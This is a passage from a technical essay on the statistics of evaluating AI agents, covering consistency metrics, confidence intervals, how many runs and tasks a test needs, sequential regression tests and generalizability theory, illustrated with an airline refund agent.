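Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of two agents that are both right 73% of the time, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other 0.30, and call the second unpredictable. The contrast is less stark in pass^2, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. For pass–fail results, pass^2 equals *μ*² + ICC × *μ*(1 − *μ*), where *μ* is pass@1, which gives 66% for the first agent and 59% for the second.

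They ran 64 trials per question on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES tests whether an agent can combine facts from several documents, and they used 50 of its 824 questions. The table gives their results for two models with web search. Its last column is the chance that two runs of the same question disagree, calculated as 2*σ*ʷ² from their published variances.

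| Questions | Model | Success rate | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
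| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's results differed between runs about twice as often as GPT-4o's, yet its ICC was roughly twice as high. GPT-4o's ICC was low because it failed nearly every question nearly every time, which left few differences between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the higher ICC that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more capable, though they also warn that a low ICC can mean either an erratic agent or a set of tasks that vary too little in difficulty. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the lower ICC and its results did differ more between runs.

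A gain in accuracy can be trustworthy even if the ICC falls, contrary to their practical rule that the ICC must rise too. Suppose the agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the others starts solving each of those others 80% of the time. It does no worse on any task and its pass@1 rises from 50% to 90%, but its ICC drops from 1 to 0.11.

The ICC estimate also depends on the number of runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, it was 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the fall to regression to the mean. A more specific cause is their formula, which estimates *σ*ᵇ² from the variance of the observed task averages. With *T* runs per task, that variance includes *σ*ʷ²/*T* of noise between runs, so the fewer the runs, the more noise the formula counts as differences between tasks.

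### Measuring consistency directly

Rabanser and colleagues leave differences between tasks out of their measure of *outcome consistency*. They run each task *K* times, take its observed success rate *p̂*, and average (2*p̂* − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes exactly half the time scores 0. On the hardest GAIA questions in the table above, this formula would give about 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for GPT-5, whereas the ICC is higher for GPT-5.

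Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task, and with five runs no task can score 0. If a task is a pure coin flip, the possible scores and their probabilities are:

- 1, when all five results agree (2 chances in 32);
- 0.36, when they split four to one (10 in 32);
- 0.04, when they split three to two (20 in 32).

Over five runs, an agent with a true consistency of 0 scores 0.2 on average, and one with a true consistency of *C* has an expected score of 0.2 + 0.8*C*. This doesn't change which of two agents comes out ahead on average, but it makes erratic agents look better than they are, and five-run scores shouldn't be compared with ten-run scores. The bias can be corrected by multiplying the score by the number of runs, *K*, subtracting 1 and dividing the result by *K* − 1. Rabanser and colleagues thank several people for finding a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated this calculation,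 so figures from early copies of the paper should be treated with caution.

The score also treats success and failure alike, which is a harder problem. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64, the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time. If the first agent improves from 10% to 50%, its score drops to 0. Rabanser and colleagues want measures independent of accuracy, but this one depends heavily on it.

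Two further measures compare the actions in different runs of a task. For each pair of runs, *i* and *j*, the first compares how often the agent took each type of action, and the second compares the order:

Distribution consistency = 1 − average JSD(**p**ᵢ, **p**ⱼ)

Sequence consistency = 1 − average lev(**a**ᵢ, **a**ⱼ) / max(|**a**ᵢ|, |**a**ⱼ|)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two runs use the same types of action in the same proportions and 1 when they share no types of action. The Levenshtein distance (lev) is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other.

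Suppose one run of the refund agent looks up the booking, looks up the policy, pays and replies, and a second does the two lookups in the other order. Their distribution consistency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of four actions, so their sequence consistency is 0.5. A third run looks up the booking, then replies with a refusal. Deleting two of the first run's four actions gives this sequence, so the sequence consistency of the first and third runs is also 0.5, although one customer got $180 and the other got nothing. Distribution consistency does distinguish the two pairs, falling to 0.69 for the second. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving more weight to differences near the end of a run, because an agent often needs to explore at the start. That would help to flag late confusion, but it wouldn't show which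 difference mattered to the customer.

*Resource consistency* covers cost, time and similar quantities. For each one, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and take exp(−average). If the standard deviation of a run's cost is half the mean, the score for cost alone is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. They count only successful runs, so that an agent doesn't look erratic just because its failed runs stop early.

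### Has reliability improved?

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were GAIA's 165 questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it.

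Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others. They chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, which the paper calls "what but not when". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, which makes their runs vary more.

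The scoring could explain part of this. A small model that fails most hard questions every time scores high on outcome consistency, and a better version scores lower when it starts to solve some of them. The overall reliability score averages consistency with how well an agent copes with disturbances, such as tool errors or reworded requests, and how well it predicts its own success. Most models already handled tool errors and changed data formats almost perfectly, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. (The score leaves out the severity of rule violations, since a good average could hide a rare disaster.) The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark.

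By contrast, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found that a stronger model's main advantage was reliability, as it was for the trained Qwen model. It tested agents on finding the root causes of system failures, three times per case, with a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol. Moving to Sol raised the share of cases that an agent solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points, but the share it solved on some tries and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. The share solved all three times therefore rose by roughly 30 points. Neither this result nor the Qwen result refutes the finding about GAIA, since they cover other kinds of work and other models. They do show that capability and reliability can rise together, and that a summary which gives credit for consistent failure can hide this.

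Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and a coding agent that tries different routes may find a better one. They reply that users can weight each measure to suit the job, or drop it. That works well for the order of actions, which may matter to a bank's auditors but not to a novelist. It works less well for outcomes, because an agent that fails every time is also consistent. Outcome consistency therefore makes sense only next to the success rate. The pass^k measure avoids this problem because it gives no credit for failures.

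They also address the objection that reliability will come with greater accuracy, since an agent that never fails is consistent. They answer that current agents are far from never failing, and that two equally accurate agents that sometimes fail can differ in whether their failures are predictable.

### Where the instability sits

All of these figures are averages, and a developer usually wants to know which tasks are unstable. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding assistants, repeated one test five times with the model GLM-5.1, which they chose because it was good enough to finish many tasks but shaky enough to show variation. The test had 16 scenarios, and the agent faced each one with a relaxed simulated user and with a rude one, which makes 32 test points. Automated checks decided whether a run passed:

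| Passes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test points | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Of the 32 points, 16 gave the same result in all five runs and 16 did not. Half the test is too large a share to call "a small set of unstable points", which is where Podivilov and colleagues say the variation is concentrated. More than half may be unstable, since a point with a 90% success rate would pass all five runs 59% of the time and look stable.

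They are right that the instability is uneven. The agent passed 72.5% of the time overall. If it had had that chance on every point, about 6 of the 32 would have passed all five runs instead of 15, and about 26 would have given mixed results instead of 16. When Bjarnason and colleagues tested two coding agents, about 37% of tasks were unstable over five tries for DeepSWE-preview and about 27% for Devstral-2.

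None of this showed in the benchmark's headline score, which averages the pass rate with ratings from language-model judges. Over the five repetitions, the score had a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.9, because gains on some test points largely canceled out losses on others. A developer who saw only the five totals would think the agent was consistent. The grid shows 16 test points that the agent both passed and failed, and for each of these the developer can compare at least one trace of a success with a trace of a failure.

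## How many runs and tasks does an evaluation need?

Suppose the airline runs its refund agent once on each of 100 test requests, and 50 of the runs succeed. The score is 50%, but another test would probably give a somewhat different score. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would produce a range containing the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The airline has to decide whether repeating the test means running the same 100 requests again or collecting 100 new ones. Scores vary more with new requests because the choice of requests is also random.

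### These tasks, or tasks like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls the two targets *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The same score estimates both, but the interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider because it also allows for chance in which questions the benchmark includes.

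A study summarized in NIST's *New Report* tested 22 language models on three sets of questions, covering science, reasoning puzzles and general knowledge in several languages. Evaluators often calculate a confidence interval from the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to the report, this interval is valid for generalized accuracy, which includes performance on new questions, but much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark even when the data don't establish which would do better on new questions.

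Keller and colleagues also fitted *generalized linear mixed models*. These models assign each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and assume that the difficulties follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve. The estimates of generalized accuracy hardly changed, but the intervals became narrower. The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions, which evaluators can check only in part.

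The models also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of systems averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the systems answered each question more consistently, but their success varied more from one question to the next. The difficulty estimates for the science benchmark had little relation to the question writers' own difficulty ratings.

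These benchmarks consist of single questions, but the distinction also applies to agents. An interval for generalized accuracy treats the tasks as a random sample from the wider universe of tasks, but few benchmarks are built that way. Their makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade or hard for current models, and no interval corrects for that. The airline can get closer to a random sample than most evaluators can, because it can draw its test requests at random from those that customers sent last month.

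### When to buy runs and when to buy tasks

Let the agent's success rate on task *i* be *p*ᵢ. Across the universe of tasks, these rates have a mean *μ* and a variance *τ*². The airline draws *N* tasks and runs each *m* times. The share of successes on one task varies for two reasons:

- The task could have been a different one, with a different success rate. This contributes *τ*².
- The *m* runs of the task could have gone differently. Their average has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*m*, which comes to E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*m* for a typical task.

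The two parts add up, and averaging over *N* independent tasks divides the total by *N*:

Variance of the score = (*τ*² + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*m*) / *N*.

If the airline cares only about these tasks, the variance doesn't include *τ*², because every repetition would use the same tasks. The *standard error* is the square root of the variance. For a large sample, a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

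Take 100 tasks with a mean success rate of 0.5 and *τ* = 0.4. Then *τ*² is 0.16, and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] equals *μ*(1 − *μ*) − *τ*², which is 0.09. (The intraclass correlation is 0.64, close to GPT-4o's on the middle level of GAIA.) The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Runs per task | For tasks like these | For these exact tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
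| 10 | 4.1 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 0 |

Running each task ten times instead of once cuts the error by more than two thirds if the result only has to hold for these exact tasks, but those 900 extra runs cut it by less than a point if the result has to hold for similar tasks too. The airline would do far better to use the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different requests, which would give a standard error of 1.6 points. An airline that wants to know how its agent will treat future customers should therefore add more tasks, while a developer who wants to know whether a change helped on a fixed test set should run each task more times.

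New tasks are rarely free, since someone has to write them and check the answers. If preparing a task costs as much as *c* runs, a budget pays for *N* tasks at *c* + *m* each. Minimizing the variance for that budget gives

*m* = √(*c* × E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / *τ*²).

In the example, if preparing a task costs as much as 16 runs, three runs per task is best. If the airline already has plenty of checked requests, *c* is zero and one run per task is best. It still needs a second run on at least some tasks, because with only one result for each, it can't separate differences between tasks from differences between runs.

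The usual starting point for this kind of analysis is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which divides the variance in the same way and gives an example in which extra runs help more. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between tasks, *τ*², is 1/12 and the average variance within a task is 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs reduce the variance of the overall score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

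Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the differences between runs, even though it takes less compute than adding runs. For example, a model might answer true-or-false questions with a single token, with success rates spread evenly as before. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each rate becomes 0 or 1 and *τ*² triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays at 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between tasks, so more runs can't reduce it.

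### An interval for one task

When the airline wants the success rate of a single task, only the number of runs matters. The textbook 95% interval is *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the share of *n* runs that succeeded. If the agent issues the refund in three of five runs, the interval is 17% to 103%.

The Wilson interval avoids such impossible values. It includes every success rate *p* that lies within *z* standard errors of the observed share, but it calculates the standard error from *p* instead of from *p̂*. The condition |*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) is a quadratic inequality in *p*, and solving it gives

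(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three successes in five now give a range from 23% to 88%, and seven in ten give 40% to 89%. These ranges are wide because the data are few. To know a success rate near 50% to within 10 points either way takes about 100 runs, and to within 5 points about 400. A rate near 95% needs only about 20 runs for the wider margin, since its results vary less.

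### Why the normal approximation fails on small benchmarks

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for benchmarks with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. Many specialized benchmarks are that small. For example, MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, has 75 tasks.

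The failure is clearest when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes all 20 tasks, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals on a real 20-question test of tool use, along with some that extended below 0% or above 100%.

They then measured how often the intervals contained the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates, simulated 200 test sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated this five times. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. So did a Bayesian interval, which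 starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and, after *S* successes in *N* questions, uses a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution. For seven successes in ten, the Bayesian interval is 39% to 89%, almost the same as Wilson. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary (35% to 93% for the same result).

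The simulation somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because the true rates came from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the normal intervals. A drop from 95% to 92.5% at 100 questions is not very serious, but the Wilson interval takes one line of code, so a tester with one result per task has little reason to use the normal interval on a small benchmark.

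Wilson's formula treats all runs as independent draws with the same success rate, so a tester with several runs per task can't simply pool them in it. For grouped results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution that is estimated partly from the data. In an agent test, each task can be a group, with its runs as the results.

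### Related tasks

Suppose the airline writes 20 situations and phrases each in five ways to get its 100 requests. An agent that misunderstands a situation will probably fail several of its versions, so the 100 results contain less information than 100 independent ones. *Clustered standard errors* allow for this by adding a term for every pair of results in the same group. In Miller's version, with *sᵢ* for the score on task *i* and *s̄* for the average,

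SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*N*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*),

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different tasks *i* and *j* in the same group. If the results within a group are unrelated, the extra terms roughly cancel. If they always agree, the airline effectively has 20 tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same situation, the variance triples and the standard error rises from 5.0 to 8.7 points.

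The correction can be just as large on real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points where the ordinary formula gave 0.44. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, the clustered error was 1.62 points instead of 0.86. On a third benchmark, RACE-H, the correction added only 10% to the standard error, so testers have to calculate it for their own data. Coding tasks from the same software project may form clusters too.

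Repeated runs of one task are the most common cluster in agent tests. In the earlier example, a tester who treats 100 tasks with ten runs each as 1,000 independent results gets a standard error of 1.6 points. The correct standard error is much larger (4.1 points) if the result is meant to apply to new tasks like these, and smaller (0.95 points) if it is meant to apply only to these exact tasks. For new tasks, the tester can get the correct figure by averaging each task's runs and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. Inspect, an open-source testing framework, does this automatically, and *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that calculates clustered and paired intervals from the output of common evaluation tools.

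Errors of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines give standard errors 40–60% too small. The true standard error would then be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the published one.

### Comparing two agents

Most tests compare an agent with something else, such as its previous version. If agents A and B face separate sets of tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the variances of each score. If they face the same tasks, the tester can subtract B's score from A's on each task and calculate the standard error of those differences. A hard task lowers both scores, so the subtraction removes much of the variation due to the choice of tasks.

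The gain is larger when the same tasks are hard for both agents. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. The correlation may be higher for two versions of the same agent. The table shows how the standard error of the difference varies with the correlation between the agents' success rates, for two agents like the one in the earlier example, each with 100 tasks, *μ* = 0.5 and *τ* = 0.4.

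| Comparison on tasks like these | 1 run per task | 10 runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of tasks | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.5 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.95 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

In the bottom row, pairing removes nearly all the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. What remains is mostly variation between runs, which running each task ten times reduces. The case for adding tasks instead of runs is therefore weaker when the two agents are nearly identical. A developer who has changed one sentence of the instructions can learn a good deal about how the two versions compare on new requests by running the same hundred tasks repeatedly.

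Occasionally a tester can pair the runs as well as the tasks. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studied coding agents that keep working after their own tests pass. It used the same recorded runs to compare rules for stopping earlier with letting the agent finish, which was possible because stopping earlier only cuts a run short. The standard error was two to eight times smaller than with independent runs, equivalent to using 4 to 60 times as many tasks. Pairing runs works only when the change leaves the earlier part of the run untouched, so it doesn't work for a new instruction at the start, which alters everything after it.

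### How many runs to detect an improvement

A tester can calculate how many runs a comparison needs before starting it. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of an agent's benchmark score when it runs each task once, and let *δ* be the smallest true difference worth detecting. If each agent runs every task *n* times, the difference between the two agents' average scores has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*).

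1. To call a difference real at the usual 5% level, the tester requires it to exceed 1.96 standard errors.
2. The observed difference falls above or below the true one by chance. For it to clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger.
3. So *δ* must be at least (1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*√(2/*n*), and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*δ*².

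The 80% is the *power* of the test, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. With *σ* = 1.5 points, a 2-point difference requires 15.7 × 2.25/4 = 8.8 runs, which rounds up to 9. Halving the difference quadruples the requirement to 35.3, which rounds up to 36. These match the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues published for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their 60,000 coding runs:

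| True difference | *σ* = 0.7 points | *σ* = 1.5 points | *σ* = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Running a 500-task benchmark nine times for each of two agents takes 9,000 task attempts, and running it 36 times takes 36,000. The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the rule assumes that the tester knows *σ*, and one or two runs per task give little or no information about it. The rule also assumes that benchmark scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this for each of their 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, and 11 passed, though they acknowledge that ten scores per combination are too few to reveal a modest departure from the curve.

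The larger omission is the variation from the choice of tasks. Here *σ* covers only the variation from rerunning the same 500 tasks, so the calculation can show whether agent A beats agent B on SWE-bench Verified, but not whether it would win on similar problems from elsewhere. For example, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold scored 34.4% with a *σ* of 1.5 points. By the two-level formula, E[*p*(1 − *p*)] and *τ*² are then both about 0.11, so the choice of tasks alone adds a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, however many times the tester runs each task.

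Miller's formula for the number of tasks includes this part:

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*m* + *σ*²_B/*m*) / *δ*².

Here *ω*² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' success rates, and *σ*²_A and *σ*²_B are their average variances within a task. If two agents are as variable as DeepSWE-preview and their success rates have a correlation of 0.7, nine runs of 500 tasks would detect a true 2-point difference on those particular tasks about 80% of the time, but a true 2-point difference on similar tasks in general only about 31% of the time. Detecting the general difference 80% of the time would take about 1,800 tasks with nine runs each.

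With 198 questions and success rates spread evenly, Miller calculates that sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Both figures are slightly too high because the calculation uses 1/9 for *ω*², while the stated assumptions give 1/12. The correct figures are about 12.9 and 6.8. The same error inflates the paper's rule of thumb that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference. For noise-free scores with a correlation of 0.5, the correct number is about 730.

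### Testing an agent after an update

Updates to an agent or its model can make the agent worse, so developers repeat a set of tests after each change. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a framework for such regression tests. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval lies at or above a required success rate and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", because a small number of runs may not justify either a pass or a fail. Suppose the airline requires 85% and the agent succeeds 90% of the time. With 45 successes in 50 runs, the Wilson interval starts at 79%, and with 90 in 100 it starts at 83%, so both results are inconclusive. With 180 in 200, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes.

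That many runs soon become expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per update. An ordinary significance test gives too many false alarms if the airline checks results as they arrive and stops once they seem clear. If it applies a 5% test after each of five equal batches and the update changed nothing, it will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time, because each test is another chance for one.

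*Group sequential* tests, long used in medical trials, allow a planned number of looks at the results by requiring a larger difference at each one. With Pocock's method and five looks, the observed difference must exceed 2.41 standard errors each time, instead of the 1.96 required for a single look. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to published results for 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping when the 95% interval reached 2.5 points either way saved 80% of the computation. Much of that saving was possible because the benchmark was far larger than such precision requires, so calculating the sample size beforehand could have saved a good part of it too.

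Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, which Bhardwaj adapts for agents, checks after every run. Suppose the agent should succeed 90% of the time and the airline wants to know if the rate has fallen to 80%. The test keeps a running total:

- A failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%, so it adds log(0.2/0.1), or 0.69.
- A success is slightly less likely at 80%, so it adds log(0.8/0.9), or −0.12.
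- The agent fails if the total reaches 2.89 and passes if it falls to −2.25. Between these limits, the airline continues testing.

The limits hold false alarms to about 5% and missed declines to about 10%. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 100 runs, while this one needs about 54 on average at either of the two success rates being compared. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for an agent that has fallen to 80%, but the paper's own formula gives 54.) Bhardwaj reports 78% fewer runs in experiments with five models and three scenarios. Savings that large are plausible when an agent's success rate is far from both rates. For example, an agent that never failed would pass after 20 runs, about 80% fewer than the fixed-size test needs.

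The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that the savings from a sequential method depend on how difficult the decision is. Such a method detects large changes quickly but can use up the whole budget on close calls.

Some newer tests remain valid no matter when the tester checks the results or stops. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) calls them *anytime valid* and describes how to build them by betting. *PACE* (2026) applies the idea to agents that revise themselves. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores tasks on which both succeed or both fail. If the new version is no better, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each remaining task. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets part of the money on the new version for each of these tasks. If the bet is half the money, a win multiplies the total by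 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty. So the developer can accept the new version as soon as the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of accepting it when it is no better, however often they check the total. Eight wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ is about 25.6), as are ten wins and one loss. To look for a decline, the developer bets on the old version instead.

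*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends such tests to several candidate updates at once. Its method, BranchCert, uses a table with a row for each version of a program and a column for each task. It fills in the scores in a random order of tasks, uses each score of the current version in every comparison, and stops when the scores so far settle whether any candidate meets the requirement. The requirement can include no loss on a set of control tasks. BranchCert can also use scores from earlier rounds to predict the missing ones. Poor predictions lead to extra runs but don't make the verdict less reliable. In six recorded series of updates, in which a language model rewrote its own instructions, BranchCert needed 19.4% of the table on average and made no wrong decisions. A version that used the worst-case value for every missing score needed 39.9%.

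BranchCert's guarantee applies only to the table of results that a full test would have produced with one run in each cell. If an agent's results vary, repeating the full test could produce a table that supports a different decision. The guarantee is therefore narrower than one about benchmark accuracy, which averages over that variation, and narrower still than one about generalized accuracy.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that continues a test until the range of plausible success rates is narrow enough. It points out that the Bayesian estimate depends on the data and the starting assumptions but not on the stopping rule. This method suits a tester who wants to describe an agent's performance, but it doesn't limit how often a team that tests every update will raise false alarms. A team that cares about false alarms needs one of the other methods.

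A regression test with a sound stopping rule can still mislead in two ways. First, it may show no significant decline because it was too small to detect one. Bhardwaj's comparison of two versions gives a pass only if the test had enough power to find a decline of the chosen size. A more direct approach is to set an acceptable loss, say 3 points, and approve the update only if the whole interval for the change lies above −3. Second, testing many scenarios separately makes false alarms more likely. With 50 independent tests at the 5% level, an update that changes nothing has a 92% chance of causing at least one. Holm's correction, which AgentAssay uses, compares the smallest p-value with a limit of 5%/50, the next smallest with 5%/49, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit.

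### What a report must state

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* finds that the statistical tools exist but that evaluators use them unevenly. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely give even the number of runs behind a pass@1 score. A reader who wants to check an interval needs to know:

- whether it covers these exact tasks or tasks like them, and in the second case how the tester chose the tasks;
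- the number of tasks, the number of runs of each, and what happened to runs that crashed or never started;
- which tasks are related, and how many independent groups they form;
- the model version, scaffold, temperature and grader;
- the formula or software behind the interval and its confidence level;
- for a comparison, the difference on the same tasks, its standard error, and the correlation between the two agents' scores;
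- the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect;
- the stopping rule, how often anyone looked at the results, and how many other comparisons the tester made.

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score and the number of questions and clusters beside it. Publishing the full grid of results, with one entry for every run of every task, would be more useful because readers could calculate both kinds of standard error, pair the results with another agent's on the same tasks, and correct for clusters that the tester overlooked.

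## Does a result still hold with a different scaffold, task set or computing setup?

The airline could measure its refund agent's success rate to within a percentage point and still know it for only one setup, if every run used the same scaffold, the same copy of the booking system and the same servers. More runs in that setup would narrow the confidence interval by averaging out the variation between runs, but they wouldn't show how the rate changes when the engineers switch to another scaffold or give the agent half as much memory.

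The two-level variance formula treats the tasks as one selection among many that could have been used. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological measurement, treats any number of conditions this way.

### Signal and error

The theory begins with the *object of measurement*, meaning whatever the test compares, such as ten models. The conditions that could have been different are *facets*. In an agent test they include the tasks, the scaffold and the grader. Each object has a *universe score*, its average over all the conditions that the result is supposed to cover. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from differences between universe scores:

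reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + error variance).

When reliability is 1, the measured scores rank the objects exactly as their universe scores would, and when it is 0, the measured differences come entirely from the conditions. Reliability also depends on which objects are compared. A test may rank a mixture of weak and strong models well but rank ten nearly equal models badly, even though it measures each model equally precisely in both cases.

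A scaffold's effect counts as error in a ranking only when it differs between models. If every model uses a better scaffold and gains ten points, the order stays the same. But suppose model A beats model B by 60% to 52% in one scaffold and loses by 50% to 56% in another. The effect of the scaffold then depends on the model, which is called an *interaction*. Running a thousand more tasks would make these four percentages more precise, but it wouldn't settle which model is better.

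In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues give the formula for ranking models over *n*ᵢ tasks and *n*ₐ scaffolds. With *V* for variance, it is

reliability = *V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*n*ᵢ + *V*(model × scaffold)/*n*ₐ + *V*(rest)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ₐ)).

- *V*(model) is the signal, the differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds.
- *V*(model × task) reflects how far particular models suit particular tasks. Adding tasks averages it out.
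- *V*(model × scaffold) reflects how far particular models suit particular scaffolds. Only adding scaffolds averages it out.
- *V*(rest) covers everything else, including chance within a run.

With unlimited tasks, the two terms divided by *n*ᵢ disappear, and reliability becomes *V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *V*(model × scaffold)/*n*ₐ). If the variances are 1, 1, 0.5 and 3.3, in the order of the list, fifty tasks and two scaffolds give a reliability of 0.77. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.80, while adding two scaffolds and keeping the fifty tasks would raise it to 0.86.

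A buyer usually chooses a complete agent, including its scaffold, so differences between scaffolds count as signal. If the scaffolds also differ in average quality (variance 0.5) and in how well they suit particular tasks (variance 1), the signal is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The error over 50 tasks is (1 + 1 + 3.3)/50, or about 0.11, so the reliability is 0.95. The same results can therefore rank agents much more reliably than models.

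### Ranking agents and ranking models

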